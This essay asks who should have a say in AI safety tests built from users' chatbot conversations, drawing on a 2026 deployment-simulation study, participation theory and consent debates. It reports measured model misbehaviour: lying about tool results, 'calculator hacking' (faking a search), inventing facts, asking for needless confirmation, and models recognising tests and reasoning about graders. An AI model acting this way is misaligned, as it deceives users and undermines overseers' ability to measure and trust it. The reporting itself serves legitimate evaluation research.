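# Who should have a say in AI safety tests built from people's data

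## How people's conversations become safety tests, and what having standing means

A safety evaluation is a test that measures how often, or under what conditions, an AI model behaves in an undesired way. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run these tests before they release a new model, and the results can inform the decision whether to release it. Some of the test material comes from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the researchers' employer, OpenAI, calls deployment simulation. The method uses an unreleased model to replay past conversations and forecasts how often that model will misbehave. The paper used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

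The people who typed those conversations were asking for help, not writing test questions. Their conversations are now used to help decide whether a product is fit for release, and someone else has chosen what counts as failure, which material to test on, who judges and what result is acceptable. Together these choices form the evaluation standard, and the dispute is over who should make them.

### From a chat to a scored test item

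Ines, an invented user, has moved to a new city and talks to a chatbot most evenings. One night she writes that her brother has multiple sclerosis, that she can't face calling him, and that she would rather talk to the chatbot than to anyone in her family. The chatbot answers, and the conversation continues for another half hour.

Whether that evening can become test material depends on which records the developer admits. Williams and colleagues took their main sample only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, employees' conversations and traffic from other companies' software. They also excluded every conversation with a file attached, because their pipeline could not process those. If Ines had uploaded her brother's hospital letter, they would have excluded her conversation for this technical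 reason. Software then removed account links and identifying details from the remaining chats (de-identification). The researchers drew user messages from these chats at random, each with the same chance of selection. They could have picked hard cases instead, but with either method someone decides whose conversations will represent everyone's.

Suppose the researchers draw the message about preferring the chatbot to her family. They keep the conversation up to and including that message, delete whatever followed, and have the new model generate a single reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, which may well hold for most of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked. Stopping after one reply seems to matter more for loneliness, because dependence on a chatbot presumably builds over weeks.

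A reply can fail a test only if it falls under a defined category. The relevant category here, "Emotional Reliance", covers replies that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the relationship between user and assistant. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. It distinguished healthy engagement from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. In the sample exchange, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The approved reply is warm, but explains that the chatbot is there to add to what people give and not to replace them. Ines might find that reply kind, but at eleven at night she might also find it dismissive. OpenAI says it uses user research and data from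 real conversations to set such definitions, but the outsiders who review them are mental health and safety experts.

A grader, either a person or a model, then decides whether each response counts as a failure. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, with fixed written instructions for each category. Human graders aren't neutral either. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies in mental health conversations, they agreed on whether a reply passed 71 to 77% of the time. A model with fixed instructions will probably be more consistent, but whoever wrote the instructions has already decided how to grade the cases on which the clinicians disagreed.

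The verdicts are added up to give a failure rate. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found 32.1 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 assistant turns in real use. Such a rate depends on what the cases are divided by. In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so the rate was five times higher when counting people. The choice of test material changes the rate even more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test set for emotional reliance built around cases that existing models handled badly. The August 2025 version of the default model passed about 51% of that set and the October version about 98%, and OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that the August model failed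 about half the time, or that GPT-5.4 failed about three times in ten thousand.

Williams and colleagues say that their estimates can inform a release decision, but they don't state an acceptable limit, the rate above which the developer would hold the model back. The only threshold they set is for detection: their audit could miss a new kind of misbehaviour rarer than roughly 0.003%. If a service sent 100 million replies a day, a rate of 32.1 per 100,000 would mean that about 32,000 of them encouraged an unhealthy attachment. Measuring the rate further can't settle whether that is tolerable, because the answer depends on how bad each of those replies is, what good the other replies do and who bears the harm.

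### Where test material comes from

Conversations like Ines's are only one source. Developers also invent prompts, by hand or with another model. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*, for instance, mentions evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Invented prompts expose nobody's private life. But the lonely person in them is whoever the author imagined, and models often recognise such material as a test, which can change how they behave. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues a detector model classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations. (Those evaluations included exam questions and coding tasks, so a well-written chat about loneliness would likely fare better.)

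In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a model, often for pay, to see what they can get it to do. This is a good way to find the worst outputs a model will produce, but it doesn't show reliably how often ordinary users will see them.

A random sample of production data, the records of real use of a released system, shows what is common. OpenAI estimates in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that the replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so the company keeps its adversarial tests. Developers can also search production data for prompts that caused earlier models to fail, as OpenAI does.

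Another source is public chat logs that people have donated. WildChat, the best-known example, gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for explicitly agreeing to the release of anonymised transcripts. Researchers outside the companies can use it, though the conversations are getting old. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites analyses that found email addresses, health conditions, passport numbers and locations in WildChat and two similar collections.

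Chat logs of either kind are intimate partly because of how chatbots feel to use. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) found that participants often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the exchange seemed private and free of judgement. But the companies keep fuller and longer-lasting records of those exchanges than users can see.

### Contributors, affected people and the public

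Three partly overlapping groups could claim a say in these tests, and the word "users" does not distinguish between them. Data contributors are people whose conversations or personal data become test material. Affected people are those whose interests the model's behaviour touches, whether or not they use it or supplied any data. The general public includes everyone else as well, even people who will never use a chatbot but care how companies treat private conversations.

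Ines is a data contributor and is also affected. Her brother is harder to classify, because his illness is in the test item, yet he never used the system, saw no privacy setting and has no account from which to object. Privacy researchers call this interdependent privacy, when one person's disclosure exposes another. *IDP-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of how well language models protect such information. De-identification would remove his name, but it could hardly remove his illness without turning the item into a different test. He is therefore a data contributor too, though he never chose to be. He is also affected, because he may hear from Ines less if a future model's replies make it easier for her to avoid her family.

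Other people belong to only one of these groups. A man who once asked for a pasta recipe and then closed his account has supplied data but has almost nothing at stake. A lonely teenager who uses only Temporary Chat has a great deal at stake but is not in the sample.

The literature on participation draws similar distinctions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) distinguishes data subjects, people who are not in the data but are affected by its use, and the wider public. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) describe people who influence AI systems and are affected by them but have no direct contract with them. From interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, they identify several types, including the "reluctant data contributor". Twelve interviews are enough to show that such people exist, but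 not how many there are. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, raises the question of whom a lab means by "the public" when its products reach many publics in many regions.

None of this makes a contributor a participant. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) hold that a person participates only if they know they are participating. Ines doesn't know that the draw selected her message.

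### What standing is, and how much of it there can be

Standing is a recognised claim to be heard, to object or to share in a decision, which makes it stronger than an invitation. A company that invites forty users to a workshop on loneliness can drop the workshop the next year without wronging anyone, but if those users have standing, dropping it is a breach they can complain about.

Standing also comes in degrees, and the usual way to sort them comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969), who had advised the government on resident participation, looked at federal urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes that professed to involve the residents of poor neighbourhoods. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power residents had over the outcome. She doesn't count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation, since their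 purpose is to "educate" or "cure" people. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because residents may hear, speak and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Partnership is the first rung where residents gain a share of that power, through negotiation. The top two are delegated power, where residents hold most of the seats or a veto, and citizen control, where they run the programme.

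Her cases show why the middle rungs of the ladder are hard to judge. At a meeting in New Haven, officials "consulted" a largely hostile crowd by asking for a show of hands on whether anyone opposed a health clinic. In Denver, planners had assumed that residents overcharged by local shopkeepers needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that those shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Both cases were consultation, and although the Denver residents changed the plan, nothing obliged the planners to listen. In Philadelphia, by contrast, a residents' council won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for its own staff and organisers, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had negotiated their differences.

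Four degrees are enough for safety tests. Arnstein's ladder has no separate rung for the power to stop something, but she includes a veto in her accounts of partnership and delegated power.

| Degree of say | Rungs of the 1969 ladder | What it could mean for the loneliness test |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Informing | The developer publishes its definition of emotional reliance and tells users that it replays their chats |
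| Being consulted | Consultation, placation | The developer surveys users about sample replies, or seats a few on an advisory panel, then decides alone |
| Co-deciding | Partnership | The developer and representatives of affected people must agree on the definition and the limit |
| Being able to stop a use | A veto, under partnership or delegated power | Representatives can block the replay of certain chats, or a release that rests on a disputed test |

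Writers on AI have adopted Arnstein's ladder. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users of AI at informing or consultation at best, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the tokenistic middle when they come without an enforceable right to influence. Arnstein herself acknowledged several of the ladder's limits, including that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and that real life might have 150 rungs. The ladder is also difficult to apply to AI because she found that partnership works best where an organised community backs its representatives and can pay for its own experts. Philadelphia's residents shared a neighbourhood, whereas the people in a random sample of chats have only the sample in common and cannot find one another.

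A say over the use of one's data is also different from a say over the standard the test applies. Ines can switch off the setting that lets the company use her chats. Her message then leaves the pool, but the test still runs on other people's messages about loneliness, with the same definition of emotional reliance, and she still talks to the model that passes it. She can make that choice alone, whereas a definition of failure applies to every user, so she could only help to shape it together with others. A say over the standard also doesn't require having supplied any data, and the teenager on Temporary Chat has as good a reason to want one as Ines does. Ajmani and colleagues make a similar distinction in a shorter ladder of their own, on which a person must first have adequate information, then a free choice to agree or refuse, and only then agency, the capacity to shape what comes of taking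 part.

Four views compete over which people should have which kind of say:

- Developers should set the standards, because they know the systems, hold the records and answer for the result.
- No one's conversations should become test material without that person's consent.
- Affected people should help to build the tests because they can recognise failures that developers and their graders miss.
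- Affected people are owed a share in the decision because they live with its consequences, even if their involvement makes the tests no more accurate.

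## The view that developers should set the standards

The first argument for letting developers set the evaluation standard is that only they have everything the work requires. Forecasting how often an unreleased model will mishandle messages like Ines's takes the model itself, recent conversations, software that reproduces the conditions of real use, and a grader that stays reliable over hundreds of thousands of replies. Developers have also watched earlier models fail, so they know which failures a sensible-looking test would miss. If outsiders who knew less chose the test material or the definitions, the forecast would probably get worse, and a bad forecast hurts everyone who uses the model, including the people the outsiders wanted to protect.

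Defenders of this view can add that the public already has representatives. Legislatures can restrict a product, regulators can demand documents and courts can award damages. A panel of forty users, by contrast, has no mandate. Aircraft passengers don't vote on how engineers test a wing's strength, and few would want to. While a panel deliberates, people also keep using the older model, which may be worse.

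When Williams and colleagues discuss outsiders, they favor involving more of them. They tested whether researchers without access to OpenAI's records could use their method, and they hope it will encourage independent audits. Their work still matters to the developers' case because it is good evidence of how much a developer can measure with data and tools that nobody else has.

### How deployment simulation works

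OpenAI published the method in June 2026. It has four steps:

1. As with Ines's message, researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, cut each conversation off at that point and have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
2. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet named, and the researchers add any they find to the list of known ones.
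3. They fix the grading instructions for every category on the list, grade the replies, and take the share that fails as the forecast.
4. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers can read the result as a forecast because they drew the prompts at random from what users actually send. If 400 of 200,000 regenerated replies fail, they expect about 200 failures per 100,000 replies after release. A score on deliberately hard prompts doesn't directly predict the failure rate after release. Williams and colleagues had to fit a line for each category through the results of just three earlier models to get a forecast from such prompts.

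The comparison after release can show the developer that it was wrong, and can show everyone else if the developer publishes the figures. But the same grader scores replies from before and after release, so if its instructions miss some manipulative replies, it misses them both times and the forecast still looks accurate. Williams and colleagues say they validated their graders but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

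The study used 1.3 million conversations with four models, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 failure categories, 11 concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern deception or poor conduct by the model, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The study covers three changes from one model to the next, but only the forecast for GPT-5.4 was made without knowledge of the outcome. The researchers reconstructed the other two forecasts afterwards.

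The audit for unnamed misbehaviour has had one success. GPT-5.1 had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. By replaying the situation before that release, they found that the audit would have caught it. Their detection limit of about 0.003% assumes that the audit catches every new type of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. (A type exactly at the limit would occur about 20 times on average, with only a one in 200 chance of occurring fewer than ten times.) Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one relatively common behaviour is weak evidence for that assumption. OpenAI also notes that the audit looked only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, so it probably wouldn't flag a new way in which a model isolates its users.

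### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two that took less work. The first came from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real user messages that had caused earlier models to fail. OpenAI currently uses this test for launch decisions and for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The second took almost no work, since it assumed that the new model would fail exactly as often as the last one.

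The simulation predicted whether failures would become more or less common better than the hard prompts did. Among failures whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the hard prompts in 7. These cases cover only disallowed content, because no hard prompts existed for the other categories. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts had drawn no failures from any model and so predicted no change. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would become rarer. The real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies, and the hard prompts got this wrong too. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

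That drop matters in practice. Developers most need to foresee large changes, so it is reasonable to look at them separately. But nobody knows before release which rates will change by that much, so a manager can't tell whether a new forecast belongs to the group in which the method is nearly always right.

The median error, which OpenAI gives as 1.5 times, is easier to apply. If a failure really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. That is impressive for events this rare, but the errors vary widely between categories. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for the two categories where the GPT-5.4 forecast beat simply reusing GPT-5.2's rate by the most, and the two where it fell short of it by the most.

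| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's record. But it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, while a guess of no change would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

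The researchers had preregistered their main claims, filing them publicly before seeing the results so that they could not pick a flattering test later. The data did not support one of these claims, that the simulation would predict better than the previous model's rates. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three). In that average, the gain on lying about tools and the loss on invented facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the older model's rates were hard to beat as predictions. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed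 by a factor of 1.5 or more.

The team revised both its forecasts and its analysis for the other preregistered comparison, with the hard prompts. It filed the original forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It then found two mistakes in its analysis. One had made the hard prompts look weaker than they were, and the other, a typing error, had made the simulation look better than it was in the comparison with the previous model. For the hard prompts, the p-value was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the new ones, and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say that nobody should call the final result confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

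The team deserves credit for publishing all of this. The episode offers evidence both for and against letting developers set the standards. A competent team caught its own errors, including one that favoured its own method. But ordinary choices by the people who ran the measurement moved a headline result from unconvincing to striking and partway back, and an outsider could not have checked those choices without the underlying records.

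Most of the largest errors seem to be engineering problems. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which let them separate errors caused by an unrealistic test environment from errors caused by users changing what they asked. The environment caused most of the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, and the researchers say they have since fixed the main suspected cause. Only people who can work on the company's own systems could have made that fix.

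### Why the test material has to look real

A test is of little use if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues used a copy of GPT-5.2 as a detector. It recognised nearly all conventional tests but classified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations.

For a second measure, closer to the actual worry, the researchers searched the model's written reasoning for passages about how somebody might grade or monitor it. They found such passages in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating on tasks. A model that reasons this way in most runs of such tests may act differently when it thinks nobody is grading or monitoring it.

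The strongest support for the premise that developers hold the data is that real conversations are hard to fake, and companies have far more of them than anyone else. When researchers used WildChat, a set of donated public chats, in place of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

Developers' advantage is larger still for agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems is unsafe, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using records of about 120,000 sessions in which its employees worked with coding agents. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after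 the researchers gave the simulating model the original code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to connected services. An outside auditor doesn't have these session or tool records. OpenAI used this simulation to test GPT-5.5 before its internal release, and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish such forecasts in their system cards, along with the checks made after release. Outsiders could then at least see how often a company had been wrong. They say that developers across the industry usually include real user prompts, picked for difficulty, in their tests, but they name no other company that replays a random sample of its users' conversations.

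### Which choices the expertise covers

Developers have real expertise, but most of it concerns measurement. Knowing how to build a realistic test environment doesn't tell them what to count as a failure. For example, the "needless confirmation" category covers a model that asks for confirmation or clarification it doesn't need instead of completing the task. The forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this less was correct, but whether that is an improvement depends on the user. An experienced programmer may find every question needless, while someone filling in a benefits form for the first time may want the model to check twice. The developer also has a commercial interest in a product that feels quick.

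*The urban right to AI* proposes a division of labour for AI systems in public space. Residents would have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts would set the technical parameters within those limits. If the same division applied to chatbots, OpenAI's engineers would keep control of the sampling and the simulation, while other people would decide which questions are needless and how many wrongly skipped questions are tolerable.

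Writing the standards can't be fully separated from measuring whether models meet them. If graders can't apply a definition consistently, they can't produce a usable failure rate, so whoever writes the definition needs constant advice from the people who will measure it. A limit of one failure in ten million replies would be meaningless, because the simulation couldn't detect whether a model met it. Defenders of the developers are right to insist that developers would have to be closely involved under any arrangement.

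Supporters of this view could also reply that some people are experts on values. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate the technical part of AI alignment, building constraints into a system, from the normative part, deciding what the constraints should be. For the normative part, they compare democratic approaches, in which affected people decide, with "epistocratic" ones that defer to experts on values. A company could take the epistocratic approach by hiring ethicists and consulting clinicians, as OpenAI did with clinicians for its mental health tests. But this argument supports rule by experts, who could equally work for a regulator or a university. It also leaves part of the case for democracy unanswered. Steingrüber and Baum examine some justifications based on better outcomes, which experts might deliver, and others based on preventing illegitimate authority, which even wise experts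 don't prevent if nobody authorised them.

### Himmelreich's argument against wider participation

Even if a choice isn't technical, it doesn't follow that the people it affects should make it. Himmelreich (2022), a philosopher at Syracuse University, argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* against the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from development and design to deployment. He published the paper ten months before ChatGPT appeared and wasn't writing about chat logs, but his five objections still apply here fairly well.

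He first argues that the demand is weakly grounded because it doesn't meet any need for legitimation. A defender of developers could add that the state must justify its power because it can tax and imprison people, while a company that adjusts a chatbot can do neither. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) considers a similar doubt about automated decision systems, the software that helps allocate jobs, loans, welfare and even pretrial release. It argues that power over people's lives needs legitimation whoever holds it, but that the right method depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the method is. Ines can stop using her chatbot, and it doesn't decide whether she gets a loan. The loneliness test would therefore still need some procedure, but one much lighter than an election might be enough.

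Himmelreich also calls participation redundant because it overlaps with existing governance. Birhane and colleagues, who support participation, partly agree. They say that some decisions are better made through democratic institutions and laws, and that participation organised by private actors cannot replace democratic politics. By this reasoning, neither a company's user panel nor its own safety team can substitute for a parliament.

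The weakness of the redundancy objection is that laws leave many questions open. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, imagine a law that permits generative AI only if its output carries a watermark. Such a law would not mean that voters had decided to let companies replace translators with watermarked AI. Similarly, a law requiring developers to test for emotional dependence would not settle which replies encourage it. *Democratising AI* (2023) considers public control through existing institutions, including Europe's standard-setting bodies and a new agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. This route needs little new infrastructure, but ordinary politics can stall it, and it covers only decisions made within democratic societies, while a chatbot's users may live under governments they cannot vote out.

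The objection that participation takes too many resources is harder to answer. According to Himmelreich, the people who are worst off lack the time, money, connections and freedom to organise that it requires. The places then go to people with time to spare. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) favours indirect democratic oversight because wide participation could be slow and expensive and would burden those who take part. Payment would help, as Wielinga and Buijsman suggest, but they concede that it won't always be enough, since people who claim benefits because they are unable to work may be equally unable to do the work of a participant. *The urban right to AI* adds that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and that the expense of participation should be weighed against the consequences of a harmful system, including repairs and lost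 trust.

How much sharing decisions with the public would slow safety testing depends heavily on which decisions are shared. Only about a month passed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and no representative body could have deliberated on each release at that pace. Definitions last longer than a single release, and Williams and colleagues used the same 20 categories for all four models. A group of affected people could spend several months deciding what counts as emotional reliance, and developers could then apply that definition to one release after another. Efficiency is therefore a strong reason not to hold a vote on every launch, but a much weaker reason not to let people help write the standard.

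Himmelreich also calls participation morally myopic, because it introduces the public's own oversights. A public panel, for example, would probably worry about extremism, which occurred in 4.6 of 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, before it worried about replies that present uncertain information as certain, which were more than fifty times as common. Severity might justify that order, but a panel that hadn't seen the figures couldn't weigh severity against frequency. That is a good reason to give participants the data, but not obviously a reason to leave the decision with developers, who also overlook things.

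Himmelreich's last objection is that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it, such as discriminatory hiring software, because more democracy need not make the software fairer. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that effectively represented oppressed groups would probably help. They accept that there may be better ways to fix the outcomes, but they base their own case mainly on how people ought to treat one another. Lin (2024), in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, notes that Himmelreich addresses only the governance of AI, and within that mainly direct and broad participation. Several of his objections would not apply to a small body of elected or randomly chosen representatives with access to the forecasts.

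Himmelreich's alternative is hard to use in defence of developers, because he does not propose to leave AI to the companies that build it. He wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government, which suggests agencies that answer better to the public. Aviation works roughly like that. The manufacturer tests the wing because it has the aircraft and the engineers, but a public authority decides what load the wing must bear. An AI developer could likewise run the simulations while an agency set the definitions and the acceptable rates. Where no agency has done so, the developer makes those choices by default, and an argument against mass participation doesn't show that the default is a good one.

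## The view that people must consent to the use of their data

Supporters of the consent view hold that nobody should use a person's conversation in a test without that person's consent, however good the test is. Ines wrote to the chatbot for help getting through an evening. The company now wants to use her message for its own purpose, a safety test, so on this view it has to ask her first.

The argument applies even without harm. Even if no human ever reads Ines's message and the test protects people like her, she has lost control over something she wrote in what felt like privacy. She might also support safety testing in general and still want to choose whether her message is used. Requiring her consent would give her the strongest degree of say, the power to stop a use, but only over her own words. This power is also fairly easy to grant, because it doesn't require a panel or agreement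 among users about what counts as a failure.

### Lessons from medical research

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether material collected for one purpose can be used for another. From 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to Arizona State University researchers who were studying the tribe's high rate of diabetes. The consent form mentioned a broader aim, studying the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and to return the blood. The later studies hadn't physically hurt anyone, and the form arguably covered the work on schizophrenia, but the donors objected because they thought they had agreed only to diabetes research.

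The Common Rule, the American regulation for federally supported research on people, now lets researchers ask for "broad consent", in which a person agrees in advance to studies that nobody has designed yet. The request must describe the research fully enough that a reasonable person would expect the permission to cover the later studies. If someone refuses, an ethics board can't later waive the consent requirement for that person's identifiable records.

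Some biobanks, which store samples for many studies, send donors updates about new uses and let them change their consent choices online. An AI developer could similarly ask users once a year which kinds of testing they accept. Asking before every release would probably train people to click "agree" without reading.

Research ethics only partly supports the consent view, however. The Common Rule also lets researchers use existing records without consent if they record the information so that nobody can readily identify the people in it. OpenAI could argue that its de-identified chats meet that condition. The Common Rule wouldn't normally bind a company using its own money, so it serves here as a model of good practice.

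### The norms under which people talk to a chatbot

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why a new use of data can be wrong even if nothing leaks. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people gave it. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes any flow of information by five elements, one of which is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information moves.

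| Element | Ines's evening chat | The replay |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ines | The company, from its records |
| Recipient | The chatbot and the company that runs it | An unreleased model and a grader at the same company |
| Subject | Ines and her brother | Ines and her brother, without their names |
| Type of information | Loneliness, family, an illness | Loneliness, family, an illness |
| Transmission principle | Ines gives it to get an answer | The company takes it because a setting allows this |

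The information hardly changes and never leaves the company, but the condition under which it flows is different, and so is the purpose. Nissenbaum treats a flow that breaks established norms as suspect, but people can justify it by showing that it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norms did. A safety test might meet that standard, since it should make chatbots better for people like Ines.

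Consent is also only one possible transmission principle. Others include a duty of confidentiality and a ban on using the chats for anything except safety. So contextual integrity explains well what bothers people about a silent replay, but it doesn't show that individual consent is the only remedy. Nissenbaum herself is a well-known critic of relying on privacy notices and "agree" buttons.

### Whether "model improvement" covers a safety test

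The setting that allows Ines's chats into the sample covers what Williams and colleagues call "model improvements". On personal ChatGPT accounts, this setting is labelled "Improve the model for everyone" and is on until the user switches it off. It relies on opt-out consent, in which silence counts as agreement, rather than opt-in consent, which requires the person to act.

If Ines had read the label and deliberately left the setting on, that would probably count as consent to a safety test, at least by the reasonable-person standard of broad consent, because finding out how a model fails is an ordinary part of improving it. The same setting lets OpenAI train models on her chats, which is arguably more intrusive. A model can retain pieces of its training text, while a replay produces a verdict that is counted in a failure rate. But "improve" suggests that her chats will make the product better,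 not that the company will use them to decide whether to release a product, under a definition of failure that she has never seen.

The default is a bigger problem than the wording. If Ines never opened the settings page, she didn't agree to anything, whatever the label said. Users who open it may still misread the choice. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people made little use of chatbots' privacy controls and many misunderstood what opting out of training does.

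Their own experiment points to a further difficulty. They showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which personal facts, such as age, income or place of birth, a language model could work out from each. The participants did only a little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to hide the fact in question, they succeeded 28% of the time. The texts were synthetic online comments, so people may judge their own chats better. If they don't, someone who consents to the use of a chat often won't know what it reveals.

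The single setting also covers both training and safety testing, so someone who dislikes helping to train a commercial product, but would gladly help catch its failures, has to accept both uses or refuse both. A separate setting for safety testing would easily fix this, and the number of people who used it would be informative.

### How 300 users judged the sharing of their chats

The best evidence on what users think comes from Tran, Lu and colleagues, who ran the survey experiment in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* to find out which norms people apply. They recruited 300 adults in the United States who used ChatGPT and showed each of them 30 vignettes, short descriptions in which somebody shares the participant's ChatGPT conversations. A computer varied seven details at random:

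- who received the chats, such as a hospital, a big tech company or a university researcher
- where the recipient was based
- what the recipient wanted them for
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether the participant had been asked for consent in advance, informed or not informed
- whether the chats were anonymised
- whether software had removed identifying details.

Participants rated how appropriate each use was, and how much it would concern them, on scales up to 100 with 50 as neutral. They made 9,000 judgements on each scale. The researchers estimated how far each detail of a use moved the ratings from a baseline. In the baseline, a US hospital receives all of a person's conversations to improve the experience of using AI, after asking for consent, anonymising the chats and removing identifying information.

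| Change from the baseline | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Participant not informed | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Participant informed but not asked | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Chats not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 |
| Purpose: studying the risks of AI to society | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Purpose: training future AI models | −0.4 | +0.5 |

Only secrecy and poor de-identification made a detectable difference. The two purposes in the table, informing people without asking them, the recipient and the type of conversation all had effects too small to tell from chance. Anonymisation's effect on concern was also too small to tell from chance.

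The finding about purpose is awkward for developers, who might expect people to mind less when their chats are used for safety research. But the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 1.7 points below the baseline to 2.5 above, so the study could have missed a modest increase in acceptance for safety research.

Participants minded if nobody told them their data was being used, but they were about as accepting of being informed as of being asked first, which is awkward for the consent view. Tran and colleagues emphasise the value of being asked in advance, but their results support notice just as well. The vignettes also said only that the participant "was asked", not whether they had agreed, so some people may have imagined saying no and having their chats shared anyway.

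Even with good procedure, people tended to rate the sharing as inappropriate. The baseline scored only 41 for appropriateness, below neutral, and the average across all vignettes was 37.6. Leaving people uninformed, skipping anonymisation and keeping identifying details would together lower the rating by less than eight points. Individual ratings varied far more than that, with a standard deviation of about 31. Apparently, ratings depended mostly on something other than the details in the vignette, perhaps a general dislike of sharing chats.

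The results also contain printing errors. The researchers give a t-value of −5.42 for "informed", which would make it one of the strongest effects in the study. This is almost certainly a misprint, because dividing the estimate (−0.37) by its standard error (0.71) gives about −0.52, which matches the printed p-value of 0.60. The appropriateness figures for China and the European Union also repeat those for two of the recipients, apparently through a copying mistake. Neither error changes the main result.

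The sample came from a paid online panel with too many men, Democrats and college graduates to represent the country. The survey also measured attitudes to hypothetical cases, and people don't always act on their attitudes. Although 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and about a quarter had used it for mental health support.

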